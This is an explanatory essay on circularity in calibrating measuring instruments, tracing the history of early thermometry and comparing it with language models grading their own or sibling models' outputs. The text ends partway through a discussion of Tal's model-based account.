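# Circularity in calibrating measuring instruments and in models that grade their own outputs

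## Calibration, grading and where a circle can arise

Calibration relates a measuring instrument's readings to values of the quantity it measures. To calibrate a new thermometer, a technician compares its readings with temperatures known from another source, usually a better thermometer. That thermometer had to be calibrated too, as did the one used to calibrate it. Calibrating the first trustworthy thermometer therefore seems to require knowing true temperatures before any trustworthy thermometer existed to measure them.

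A newer version of the difficulty arises in artificial intelligence, where developers use large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, to score the output of language models. Often the grader is the same model that produced the output, or one closely related to it. A high score may then mean that the output was good, or only that the grader has the same faults as the model that produced it.

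### From a reading to a temperature

Suppose someone lowers a sealed glass tube of mercury, with a millimetre scale beside it, into a warm bath, and the column stops at 140 mm. This reading is the instrument's *indication*. JCGM's entry *4.1 indication*, in the official vocabulary published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, adds that an indication and the value being measured need not be quantities of the same kind. Here the indication is a length, but the quantity being measured is a temperature. The *outcome* is the claim people want to make about the bath, such as "this water is at 50 °C, give or take half a degree". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* makes the same distinction and stresses that getting from the indication to the outcome takes assumptions about the instrument, the object and the surroundings.

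Calibration supplies the bridge, and JCGM defines it in two steps. The technician first puts the tube into baths of known temperature and writes down the heights: say 40 mm in melting ice, at 0 °C, and 240 mm in boiling water, at 100 °C. The technician then turns this record around, so that it leads from a height to a temperature. If the column rises evenly between those two points, each degree takes up 2 mm, and

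t = (h − 40) / 2,

with the height h in millimetres and the temperature t in degrees Celsius. A height of 140 mm gives 50 °C. This equation is the *calibration function*. It could equally take the form of a curve, a table or a correction to add to the reading, as the Collège Français de Métrologie's *What is a calibration?* explains. The "if" carries a lot of weight, because checking that mercury rises evenly with temperature already seems to take a thermometer.

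The known temperatures come from *measurement standards*. JCGM's entry *5.1 measurement standard* defines a standard as a realization of the definition of a quantity, with a stated value and uncertainty, used as a reference. If the standard is itself a thermometer, its accuracy must also be established. This chain of calibrations can end at a standard such as a triple-point cell, a sealed vessel in which ice, liquid water and water vapour exist together, which happens at only one temperature. According to JCGM's entry *5.10 intrinsic measurement standard*, the value of such a standard is assigned by consensus and needs no comparison with another standard of the same type. Consensus can fix a point on the temperature scale, but it does not establish how mercury behaves between fixed points.

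Suppose now that someone reads the tube twenty times in the same bath. Some readings come out slightly high and others slightly low, because the eye wavers and the bath is never quite still. This is *random error*, which varies unpredictably from one repeat to the next and which, as JCGM notes, people generally assume to average out at zero. Suppose also that the tube has slipped in its mount and sits 2 mm too high against the scale. Every result is then 1 °C too high, and this is *systematic error*. If T is the true temperature, b the systematic error and eᵢ the random error of the i-th reading, the result of that reading is

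xᵢ = T + b + eᵢ.

Averaging n independent readings shrinks the random error roughly in proportion to 1/√n but leaves the bias b unchanged. The National Cancer Institute's *Types of Measurement Error* likewise notes that repeating a biased diet questionnaire does not reduce its bias.

The systematic error b is easy to subtract once it is known, but JCGM says a systematic error may be unknown. Course material from Iowa State University explains that it can stay unknown because seeing a pattern in the errors requires some idea of what the true value should be. More thermometers from the same workshop will not help if every tube slipped the same way, because they will all agree and all read a degree too high. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a general worry about treating agreement among inaccurate measurements as a sign of truth.

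### Language models as graders

A *judge* is a language model that scores or compares outputs, and a *candidate* is a model whose outputs it judges. *Open Rubric System* (2026) credits Zheng and colleagues (2023) with the practice, usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge's prompt contains a question, one or more answers and marking instructions. In the single-score format, the judge returns a number; under a sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it writes out its reasoning and then gives a whole number from 1 to 10. In the pairwise format, the judge picks the better of two answers. Developers may also supply a rubric, which lists criteria or describes what earns each score, or a reference answer, which is useful for factual questions the judge may not be able to answer. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) associates pairwise comparison with collecting preferences, and single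 scores with tasks that need an absolute rating, such as marking a student's proof.

A *reward model* is a judge that needs no written instructions. It learns from examples of preferred and rejected answers to output one number per answer, usually without an explanation. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that the model's criteria come from its training data.

When a language model judges an answer and gives it an "8", the 8 is an indication and "this is a good answer" is an outcome. The step from one to the other needs calibrating, just as the step from the height of a mercury column to a temperature does. Judges also make both random and systematic errors. A language model normally picks its words partly by chance, so the same prompt can yield a 7 and then an 8. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) reports a systematic error. When the order of the score options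 in a rubric was varied, some judges favoured the first option and others the last. Asking the same judge again with the same list will not remove this bias, but shuffling the list a few times and averaging the scores reduced the error for most models. The bias can be detected without knowing the true quality of any answer, because that quality cannot depend on the order of the list, so a score that changes with the order must contain error.

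People use the scores mainly to rank systems, train models and decide whether to release them. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft uses OpenAI's models to assess the relevance of Bing's search results, and such assessments are used to compare search systems. In one of the comparison runs in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), OpenAI's o3-mini graded each response on a Likert scale, and a linear formula converted the grade into a reward for the model in training. The formula only rescales the indication and is not a calibration function, because no standard of quality went into it. Before approving a model for release, a developer may have a judge check the model's answers for dangerous or deceptive content, then count the failures. An error by the judge can put a system in the wrong place in a ranking, carry over into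 the model being trained, or lead the developer to release an unsafe model.

### Definition, justification and cause

A circle of support is a chain of reasons that leads back to the claim it was supposed to support. People call several different arrangements "circular", some of which do more harm than others.

A circle can arise in the definition. If someone defines temperature as whatever this tube shows, the slipped tube is no longer wrong. Dietz and colleagues give an example from search engines, using BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. If the top ten documents that BM25 finds are defined as the relevant ones, BM25 will have perfect precision in its top ten. Circles like this cause harm when people read a stipulated result as a finding, but they can be harmless. Until 1960 a metal bar served as the standard metre, and people understood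 that it was one metre long by definition.

Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, argues that a circle arises whenever a language model writes the answer key for a test of search systems. No system can score above the key, so a system that is better than the model loses marks where the system is right and the model is wrong. Soboroff accepts that a key written by people also sets a ceiling, at human performance, but people chose human performance as the target.

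A circle in justification arises when an instrument's own output is the evidence that the instrument works. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared such reasoning to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him. In the standard example, due to the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, a driver named Roxanne has never checked her fuel gauge. She reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that gauge and tank agree. After many days of recording only agreement, she infers that the gauge is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* distinguishes this from ordinary logical circularity, in which the conclusion appears among the premises. Roxanne's premises do not include the claim that the gauge is reliable, but she is not justified in accepting them unless she already takes the gauge to be reliable.

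In the remaining case, *causal dependence*, the circle is in the world rather than in anyone's reasoning, because the instrument has helped to shape the thing it measures. If the slipped thermometer controls a heater set to 20 °C, the heater runs until the thermometer reads 20, and the room settles at 19. The reading matches the setting exactly, but this doesn't show whether the room is at the right temperature. A second thermometer would show the missing degree.

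Dietz and colleagues ran essentially this experiment on search systems. They took entries from a 2024 track of TREC, an annual evaluation sponsored by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and reordered their results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to label documents for relevance. Then they scored the reordered results on a scale from 0 to 1, once with Umbrela's labels and once with human ones. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 with Umbrela's labels but only between 0.68 and 0.72 with human labels. The two sets of scores differed on which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice the rate for the original entries. The reordering improved the systems' scores under human labels too, but it left Umbrela's labels no longer useful for measuring how good the systems were.

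Circularity can be unintentional. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), a paper on the automatic scoring of written reports, warns that the writer and the scorer may accidentally depend on each other because they share an underlying model or merely use similar prompts.

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that a language model's judgment is the same kind of thing as the text it judges, so using one to justify the other is circular by construction and calibration cannot fix it. This argument seems too strong, since two thermometers also produce the same kind of output, and comparing them can still reveal a fault in one. Soboroff, who is critical of model-written answer keys, points out that a human assessor's verdict on a document is a prediction of relevance, just as a search engine's is. According to Soboroff, a model can be a useful grader if it has information that the systems under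 test lack, such as human verdicts on the test questions. So a check can be useful even when the judgment and the text are the same kind of thing, but it might be worthless if they share the same errors.

### A test for vicious circles

In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum identifies what is wrong with Roxanne's procedure by defining a "no-lose investigation". Before such an investigation starts, the investigator has no justification for some claim, knows that the investigation will not justify the claim's denial, and knows that it will justify the claim if the claim is true. In Titelbaum's example, a king wants to find out whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to spend an evening telling tales of conquest, true ones if he has any and convincing inventions if not. It would be absurd for the king to learn the answer this way, because he will hear much the same tales in either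 case, and an inquiry can support a claim only if it could also have counted against it.

Applied to instruments, this idea means asking whether the check would have come out differently had the instrument been wrong. If not, the circle is vicious, because the instrument would pass whether or not it worked. Titelbaum avoids this wording because "would have" invites disputes about which other possible situations count, and relies instead on what the investigator knows in advance. The problem is more manageable with an instrument, because one can name a particular error and work out whether the check would show it, though a check that catches one error can miss another.

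The question rightly does not rule out every circle. The philosopher William Alston argued that nobody can show sense perception to be reliable without relying on perception. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, hold that a blanket rejection of reasoning like Roxanne's is unwarranted and that fairly modest restrictions are enough. Some circles that look vicious can also be avoided. Using a mercury thermometer to test whether things expand when heated looks circular, since the thermometer works by expansion. Allan Franklin and colleagues, quoted on this case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answer that one can first calibrate it against a constant-volume gas thermometer, which does not presuppose the law under test. A mistake about mercury could then show up as a disagreement between the two thermometers.

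Suppose a factory prints a 30 cm ruler 2% too short. Its owner draws a line from the zero mark to the 30 mark, lays the ruler back on the line, and reads 30. The reading would be 30 whatever the ruler's printed length, so this check cannot detect the error. But the owner could also set a pair of dividers to the first ten centimetres and step them along to the next ten. If the marks crowd together towards one end, the dividers won't land on the 20 mark. Comparing the ruler with itself can therefore show that its marks are uneven, but not that its overall scale is wrong.

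Suppose a language model takes a chemistry exam and grades its own answers. It gives the boiling point of ethanol as 87 °C, when the correct figure is about 78 °C. When grading, it produces the same wrong figure, compares it with the answer, and marks the answer correct. It would have done the same if 87 °C were right, so the mark is no evidence of whether that answer is correct. Self-grading may still catch arithmetic errors, because a model that does a calculation twice may not make the same mistake both times. Checking against a printed table of boiling points would reveal the ethanol error, but checking against an answer key written by the same model probably would not. A *sibling model*, one with the same developer, base model or training pipeline, may or may not catch the error, depending on whether it learned the same mistake.

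The ruler and the exam fail for the same reason, but model judges have a further problem. A judge may have written the answer it scores, and whatever caused it to write a wrong answer is still present when it scores that answer. Ordinary instruments don't have this problem. A thermometer draws a little heat from a small cup, by an amount a physicist can calculate, but a slipped scale does not affect which baths are hot.

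This matters even for simple comparisons. The slipped tube adds the same b to every bath, so b cancels when someone compares two of them:

(T₁ + b) − (T₂ + b) = T₁ − T₂.

A thermometer that is off by the same amount in two baths still identifies the warmer one. But suppose a judge adds b₁ to the score of its own answer and b₂ to the score of another's. If the true qualities are q₁ and q₂, the scores differ by (q₁ − q₂) + (b₁ − b₂), so the worse answer scores higher if the biases favour it by more than the difference in quality. Whether judges rate their own answers above their true quality, a tendency called *self-preference*, is an empirical question. It is hard to settle because a strong model's answers may deserve the higher score.

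## The problem of calibrating the first thermometers

The mercury tube's calibration function assumes that mercury rises by the same amount for every degree. Eighteenth-century thermometer makers had to make a similar assumption about whichever liquid they used. They had no calibrated thermometer to check it against, and thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings at the same temperature.

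### The problem of nomic measurement

The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang named this difficulty the *problem of nomic measurement* in the book *Inventing Temperature* (2004). "Nomic" means "having to do with laws". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, sets the problem out in four steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Someone wants to measure a quantity X.
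2. Nobody can observe X directly, so the measurer infers it from an observable quantity Y.
3. The inference needs a law that gives X as a function of Y: X = f(Y).
4. Nobody can discover or test the form of f by experiment, because that would take values of X as well as of Y.

For the tube, X is the temperature of the bath, Y is the height of the column, and f is the calibration function. Melting ice and boiling water provide two pairs of values, as long as ice always melts at one temperature and water always boils at another. A straight line passes through these two points, but so do infinitely many curves, and they give different temperatures for a height of 140 mm.

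Suppose a maker fills three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, marks each one 0 in melting ice and 100 in boiling water, and divides the space between the marks into a hundred equal parts. Chang gives these readings for the three of them in the same baths:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

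If mercury expands evenly, alcohol expands slowly at first and faster later, gaining 22 divisions over the first 25 degrees and 30 over the last 25. But mercury's expansion slows down if alcohol is the one that expands evenly, from about 1.14 divisions per degree at the bottom of the scale to 0.83 at the top. Rudnyi (2025) also points out in *The Problem of Coordination* that whichever liquid serves as the standard, the other's rate of expansion varies with temperature.

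Taking more readings does not help. Let M(T) and A(T) be what the mercury and alcohol thermometers read at true temperature T. Comparing the two in many baths reveals a function r that leads from one reading to the other:

A(T) = r(M(T)).

Any steadily rising curve for M that starts at 0 and ends at 100 fits every comparison exactly if A is set equal to r(M). Finer readings determine r more precisely but do not narrow the choice of M.

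A thermometer maker can at least rule out water as the liquid. Water contracts as it warms from 0 °C to about 4 °C and then expands, so the column falls before it rises, and the same height can mean two different temperatures. To notice this, the maker only has to know that the bath is getting warmer, not by how much. Mercury and alcohol both keep rising as the bath warms, so the maker can't use this test to choose between them.

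Philosophers call this general difficulty the *coordination problem*, the problem of how to link a quantity in a theory to the procedures that measure it. *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* (Tal, 2013) illustrates it with mass. Testing a theory of mass requires a reliable way to measure mass, but showing that a method is reliable requires some theory of how mass relates to force and motion. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen divides the problem into two questions, which Rudnyi applies to temperature: what counts as a measurement of temperature, and what is temperature? Each is hard to answer without first answering the other.

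### Fixed points that moved

So far we have taken the two end marks for granted. A *fixed point* is a phenomenon that always occurs at the same temperature, and thermometer makers took a long time to agree on any. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman marked thermometers by his own standard. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lists candidate fixed points from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, including the greatest heat of summer, melting butter, blood heat, and the cellars of the Paris Observatory.

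A *thermoscope* can test whether a fixed point is fixed, which avoids the second circularity of using a thermometer for the test. A thermoscope, such as a sealed tube of liquid with no numbers on it, shows which of two things is hotter but not by how much. If its column stands higher in one pot of boiling water than in another, and returns to its earlier height when the thermoscope is moved back to the first pot, the two pots are not equally hot.

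Boiling water failed this kind of test. In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee on the problem, chaired by the chemist Henry Cavendish. According to the University of Cambridge, even the best makers' thermometers differed by 2 or 3 °F in where they marked the boiling point. Some of this disagreement was easy to deal with. Water boils at a lower temperature when the air pressure is lower, so the committee specified a standard pressure. The mercury in a thermometer's stem can be cooler than the mercury in its bulb, so the committee recommended immersing the whole instrument.

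Boiling itself was harder to standardise. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s marked with two boiling points, one at about 204 °F, where water "begins to boyle", and one at 212 °F, where it "boyles vehemently". Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher who sat on the committee, had earlier suspected that dissolved air made water bubble too early, and had spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the air out. The University of Cambridge's *De Luc's work on boiling* reports that the purified water reached 112.2 °C at normal pressure before it exploded into vapour. In the 1810s the chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2 °C in a glass vessel and at 100 °C in a metal one. Chang repeated several of these experiments in 2004 and 2007, and saw differences of 3 °C between vessels and temperatures of 108 to 109 °C in water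 with most of its air removed.

Chang notes the irony that people discovered variations in water's boiling temperature with thermometers whose makers had assumed that water always boils at 100 °C. This circularity does little harm, because a thermometer marked in one pot of boiling water can still show that another pot is hotter, as long as it responds consistently. The figure of 112.2 °C also depends on extending the scale past its upper mark, which assumes that the liquid keeps expanding as it did below that mark.

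Cavendish proposed hanging the thermometer in the steam instead of the water. De Luc could not see why steam should have a steadier temperature than the water it had just bubbled through. The committee made steam its main recommendation anyway, because the readings were steadier. University of Cambridge's *Is the steam point more fixed than the boiling point?* describes how the Genevan physicist François Marcet confirmed the steadiness of steam in 1842: with the water above 105 °C, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100 °C. Around 1880 the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken found that steam can cool below its usual condensing temperature without turning back into water if the air has no dust in it. The committee's steam had kept a steady temperature partly because ordinary air is dusty. Nobody on the committee knew this, and thermometer makers used the steam point long before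 they could explain it correctly.

Steady end marks still leave the readings of 50 and 44 unreconciled.

### Is there a right answer between the marks?

*Operationalism* removes the problem by denying that there is a separate X to find. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. On this view, mercury and alcohol thermometers measure different quantities, mercury-temperature and alcohol-temperature, so their readings do not conflict and nobody has to test f.

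Bridgman's example, which NYU quotes, is that the distance to a star and the distance to a goalpost come from entirely different procedures, so it takes evidence to show that they are distances in the same sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Bridgman wanted experimenters to check that a concept still meant the same thing whenever they applied it in a new domain. That is good advice for anyone who has used a mercury thermometer successfully at 30 °C and wants to use it at 300 °C.

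The main objection is that operationalism automatically makes every instrument reliable, even one whose tube has slipped in its mount. The philosopher Carl Hempel also complained that the view multiplies concepts when science needs fewer and simpler ones. Bridgman allowed one name for two quantities when their measurements agree within experimental error, but a six-degree gap between mercury and alcohol thermometers is too wide to meet that condition.

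*Conventionalism* keeps a single concept of temperature and treats the choice of f as a decision. In *Critique of the Concept of Temperature*, the physicist Ernst Mach held that temperature numbers depend on three conventions: using volume as the sign of how hot something is, choosing a substance, and choosing a rule that pairs numbers with volumes. Until people make these choices, Mach thought, there is no fact about which liquid expands more evenly. He was astonished that two careful physicists, Dulong and Petit, wrote that glass does not expand uniformly, and he asked by what criterion they could tell.

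Mach's best example is a scale that the chemist John Dalton proposed. On the ordinary scale based on a gas, equal steps of temperature add equal amounts of pressure. On Dalton's scale, every rise of ten degrees multiplies the pressure by 1.0179. Both scales put hotter things above colder ones, and no experiment with the gas alone can show that one of them is wrong. But they differ on whether there is a lowest temperature, which looks like a question of fact. On the ordinary scale, the pressure would reach zero at −273 °C. On Dalton's scale, each step down divides the pressure again, so it never reaches zero and the scale has no lowest number. Mach concluded that people should be careful not to mistake a property of their numbering for a property of heat.

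The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later made the idea more exact. A *coordinative definition* is a statement that looks like a factual claim but works as a rule for applying a concept. Reichenbach's example is "a measuring rod retains its length when transported". If a universal force stretched everything equally during the journey, no measurement could reveal it, so Reichenbach treated the statement as a rule for deciding when two lengths are equal, which is neither true nor false. "Mercury expands evenly" could be such a rule for temperature. *Coordination and Measurement* draws attention to an earlier and deeper version of the idea in Reichenbach's work of 1920, in which some principles of this kind are needed before anyone can identify a physical quantity at all.

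If f is only a rule, we need a reason to prefer one rule to another. A common reason is simplicity, which favors the thermometer that makes the laws of heat easiest to write down. Tal objects that this leaves out most of what happened. Physicists settled on air in the middle of the nineteenth century after detailed experiments on which thermometers gave reproducible results, but the conventionalists attributed such choices to mere convenience. Tal also objects that they treated a change of standard as sudden and arbitrary, when in practice standards tend to improve gradually. The first objection seems less damaging to Mach than to later conventionalists, because Mach wanted a scale that people everywhere could compare and construct accurately, and finding out which substances allow this requires experiments.

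A *realist* holds that the bath has one temperature whether or not anyone measures it, so at most one of the three thermometers is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this view explains why scientists talk about error and try to reduce it, and why new methods tend to be more accurate than old ones. It also explains why different methods often agree, because they respond to the same fact. But believing that there is a right answer does not help anyone find it, and the problem of nomic measurement is hardest for the realist, who needs some way to know a temperature without reading it off a thermometer.

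### De Luc's mixtures

De Luc thought that mixing water could provide one. Take equal weights of water at 0 °C and at 100 °C, both known from the fixed points, and mix them in an insulated vessel. The mixture should be at 50 °C. More generally, weights w₁ and w₂ at temperatures t₁ and t₂ should give

t = (w₁t₁ + w₂t₂) / (w₁ + w₂).

Calculating this figure requires only a pair of scales and the two fixed points, so a thermometer that matches it at every proportion of hot to cold should be the true one.

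De Luc published the results in 1772, using a scale with 80 degrees between melting ice and boiling water. According to NYU, when the calculated temperature was 40.0, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, camomile oil 37.2, thyme oil 37.0, saturated salt water 34.9, alcohol 33.7 and plain water 19.2. On a 100-degree scale, mercury would read about 48.3 and alcohol about 42.1 at a calculated temperature of 50. De Luc wrote of mercury, "Certainly nature gave us this mineral for making thermometers", but his own figures show that it was imperfect. Its reading changed by 5.3 degrees for every five calculated degrees near the boiling point, but by only 4.6 near the freezing point.

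The calculation contains an assumption about water. The *specific heat* of a substance is the amount of heat needed to warm a given quantity of it by one degree. De Luc assumed that water's specific heat is the same at every temperature, so that the heat that cools hot water by one degree warms an equal weight of cold water by one degree. To see how much depends on this, suppose that the specific heat changes steadily, and is 1 − kt at temperature t. If the hot water loses exactly as much heat as the cold water gains, the temperature T of a half-and-half mixture satisfies

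T − kT²/2 = 50 − 2500k.

If the specific heat is constant (k = 0), T is 50, De Luc's value. If it falls by 13% between freezing and boiling, T is about 48.3 and mercury's reading was correct. The specific heat would have to fall by about half for alcohol's reading to be correct. If it rises by 10%, T is about 51.2 and mercury's error is larger than De Luc believed.

Contemporaries disagreed about whether the mixture was hotter or cooler than De Luc's formula gives. Many of them thought heat was a fluid, called caloric. Dalton held that a body's capacity for caloric shrinks as its volume does. Hot and cold water take up slightly less room after mixing, so he inferred that the mixture must be hotter than the formula gives. The mineralogist René-Just Haüy followed a rival version of the theory, in which some of the caloric expands a body instead of warming it, and more of it does so at low temperatures.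 On that theory the mixture must be cooler than the formula gives. Dalton wrote in 1808 that mixing water was of little use for finding the true mean temperature until somebody had settled whether water's specific heat is constant.

Testing directly whether water's specific heat is constant would mean adding equal amounts of heat to water and checking whether its temperature rises by equal steps, which requires a thermometer with a trustworthy scale. Later measurements, made with better thermometers than De Luc had, showed that the specific heat of liquid water varies by only about 1% between freezing and boiling, so his assumption was a good one. In 1772, though, the experiment could show only how much water's specific heat would have to vary for each liquid's readings to be right. That gave some reason to prefer mercury to alcohol, since a 13% change is easier to accept than a 50% change.

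Others argued from theory that gases must expand evenly. In 1802 Gay-Lussac and Dalton each reported that all gases expand by the same fraction when warmed by the same amount. This suggested that the expansion was the effect of heat alone, without the attractions between molecules that complicate the expansion of liquids. In 1821 Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a proof that the volume of a gas at constant pressure is a true measure of temperature. His proof relied on assumptions about how particles of caloric repel one another, but nobody could observe the particles or their repulsion. Chang also objects that even if temperature alone determines how far a gas expands, a graph of the expansion against temperature need not be a straight line.

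### Regnault's comparability test

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault dealt with the problem by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with one another in the same bath, a property he called *comparability*. He did not try to show that any thermometer gave the true temperature. The comparability requirement depends on what Chang calls the *principle of single value*, that a real physical property has no more than one definite value in a given situation. If two mercury thermometers in one bath read 300 and 305, at least one is wrong, and this conclusion requires no assumptions about what temperature is or how heat behaves.

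For mercury, Regnault varied the glass. The bulb of a thermometer expands as well as the liquid, so the height of the column depends on both. All the thermometers agreed at 0 and 100. Regnault then heated them further, alongside an air thermometer. NYU gives these readings in degrees Celsius, arranged here with the air thermometer's readings along the top:

| Glass around the mercury | Air at 150 | Air at 200 | Air at 250 | Air at 300 | Air at 350 |
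| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choisy-le-Roi crystal | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
| Ordinary glass | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
| Green glass | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
| Swedish glass | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass differ by up to 0.6 degrees when an air thermometer reads 150, and by up to 6.5 degrees when it reads 350. The case against mercury doesn't depend on the air thermometer being right, because mercury in crystal and mercury in ordinary glass give different readings at the same high temperature.

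Regnault tested air thermometers by varying the density of the air. These thermometers hold air at a nearly constant volume and measure temperature by its pressure. At the freezing point, the pressure was about 763 mm of mercury in one thermometer and about 583 mm in the other, so the second held roughly a quarter less air. In baths from about 96 °C to 340 °C, their readings never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. Regnault declared the air thermometer perfectly comparable and resolved to use only air thermometers above 100 °C.

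Regnault also compared an air thermometer with one filled with a second gas (sulfuric acid, according to NYU). The two agreed near 98 °C, but when the air thermometer read 320.68 °C, the other read 317.73 °C. This undermined the argument from the uniform behaviour of gases. At most one of the thermometers could be right where they disagreed, and the comparison did not show which, if either, it was.

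Regnault used mercury thermometers, which he had already shown to be unreliable, to measure the temperature of the air in the thin connecting tubes outside the hot bath. Chang argues that this was acceptable because the tubes held little air, so an error there made only a small difference, and because they stayed at fairly low temperatures, where mercury and air thermometers agree well. Regnault was also testing whether the final readings agreed, not whether each step in producing them was justified.

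Regnault's test needed very few assumptions compared with De Luc's. When a thermometer failed De Luc's test, its defenders could blame the water because, as the physicist Pierre Duhem observed, an experiment can only condemn a group of hypotheses together. Mercury's defenders had fewer ways to reject Regnault's result, since his test involved no theory of heat and no claim about specific heats. They could still have said that only mercury in ordinary glass counts as a proper thermometer. That type would have passed, at least until somebody varied some other condition. The same applies to air thermometers. The philosopher Granados Mateo points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that one can always think of another condition to vary, so deciding when to stop takes judgement.

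Comparability can rule out a type of thermometer whose instruments disagree with one another, but it can't show that a consistent type is accurate. If all air thermometers have the same error at a given temperature, they will still agree. Regnault's two thermometers could have shared an error of ten degrees in the middle of the scale and still have agreed to within 0.29 degrees.

Dalton's numbering can be applied to air thermometers by keeping 0 and 100 at the fixed points and relabelling the rest of the scale, so that equal steps of temperature multiply the pressure by a constant factor instead of adding a constant amount. A bath that was at 50 is now at about 54. Two thermometers filled with air at different densities still agree after the relabelling, because their pressures have risen by nearly the same proportion, so both the old and new scales pass Regnault's test. Choosing between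 them took further arguments, including the theory behind absolute temperature, a scale meant not to depend on any particular substance. The test may also fail to single out one type of thermometer. Thermometers of the same type could agree perfectly with each other but disagree with those of another type that also passes, or every type could fail.

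## Whether agreement and repeated correction can justify a measurement

The main evidence for Regnault's air thermometers was that they agreed with one another. *Foundationalists* would want more, because they hold that some beliefs need no support from other beliefs and that all other justified beliefs rest on these. Such beliefs are hard to find in thermometry, where people needed thermoscopes to test the fixed points and a thermometer to learn how a liquid expands. *Coherentists* about measurement instead hold that instruments, models and theories justify one another by fitting together.

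Roxanne's beliefs about her fuel gauge also fit together, since gauge and tank agree every time she looks. A coherentist therefore has to explain why scientific measurement is any better. Hasok Chang, Bas van Fraassen and Eran Tal have each offered an explanation.

### Starting with imperfect instruments

In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang describes an instinct that true science must start from a firm foundation, and says that in practice it repeatedly does not. Instead, people improve a measure in stages through what he calls *epistemic iteration*, where each stage starts from the previous one and corrects or adds to it.

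People first judged hot and cold by touch. They could accept the thermoscope because it roughly agreed with touch, with readings that rose near a fire and fell in snow. Later they trusted it over touch. Caves feel cool in summer and warm in winter, but a thermoscope shows that they are warmer in summer, as Isaac notes in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism* (2019). According to NYU, Chang calls this kind of progress *self-correction*, and compares it to looking through scratched glasses and seeing the scratches. *Enrichment* is progress that adds to what came before without overturning it, as when thermometer makers put numbers on a thermoscope.

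Repetition can remove some errors completely. When Daniel Fahrenheit measured the temperature of mixtures, the warmth of the mixing vessel affected the result. To avoid this, the vessel should start at the temperature of the mixture, but that is what the experimenter is trying to measure. Chang suggests starting the vessel halfway between the temperatures of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, then bringing the vessel to the measured temperature and repeating the process.

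Suppose someone mixes two parts of water at 100 °C with one part at 0 °C, which should give 66.7 °C, in a vessel that takes a tenth as much heat per degree as the water does. If the vessel starts at 50 °C, the mixture comes out at 65.2 °C. Repeating the experiment with the vessel starting at 65.2 °C gives 66.5 °C, and one more round gives 66.65 °C. Each round leaves an eleventh of the previous error, so a poor first guess does little harm. If the thermometer reads one degree high, the experimenter will still bring the vessel and the mixture to the same temperature, 66.7 °C, but will record it as 67.7 °C. Repetition reduces the error caused by the vessel without correcting the thermometer.

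Newton's method for solving equations similarly starts from a guess and improves it step by step, though it can fail if the guess is too far off. A mathematician can check the final answer by putting it back into the equation, but a thermometer maker has no such check because nobody has a list of true temperatures. Chang concludes that truth may be the aim of science, but people cannot use it to judge scientific progress. They have to use qualities they can check, such as consistency, scope, simplicity and success in predicting new phenomena.

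Chang thinks the circle is not vicious because the earlier stage only needs to be good enough to start from, and the later stage may show that it was wrong. Roxanne never checks her gauge in a way that could show it was wrong. But this changes the question, because Chang explains how a measure can improve by standards people already accept, which is less than showing that its values are correct.

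### From above and from within

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes van Fraassen's two ways of looking at this history. Looking *from above* means using current physics to explain why the old instruments worked as well as they did. Looking *from within* means considering what people had at the time. A thermometer maker in the 1770s had thermoscopes, fixed points, De Luc's mixtures and rough ideas about heat, which gave some reason to choose mercury over alcohol.

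People refine their understanding of what temperature is and what their instruments measure together. They don't have to settle what temperature is before building an instrument, or build one with no idea what it measures. Van Fraassen holds that this process seems viciously circular only to those who insist on a starting point free of assumptions. They would need what he calls an "impossible god-like view", with separate access to nature, theory and measurement practice.

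The current theory of heat can count against an eighteenth-century thermometer as well as for it. Later work supported De Luc's assumption about water, but also showed that the steadiness of the steam point depends on dust in the air. So the view from above isn't a no-lose investigation like Roxanne's, even though physicists tested the theory with descendants of the instruments it now explains. It is a weaker test of the instruments in use today, because nobody can yet look back on them from a later theory.

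### Calibrating with models

Chang and van Fraassen explain how measurement improves over decades, while Tal is more concerned with what happens when someone calibrates an instrument now. On Tal's *model-based account*, getting from an indication to an outcome always requires a model, a simplified description of how the instrument, the object and the surroundings affect one another. The same indication can therefore lead to different outcomes. A height of 140 mm in the mercury tube means 50 °C under the simplest model, but 49 °C under one that includes the 2 mm slip in the mount.

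Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, sets out Tal's three conditions for calibrating one measurement procedure against another:

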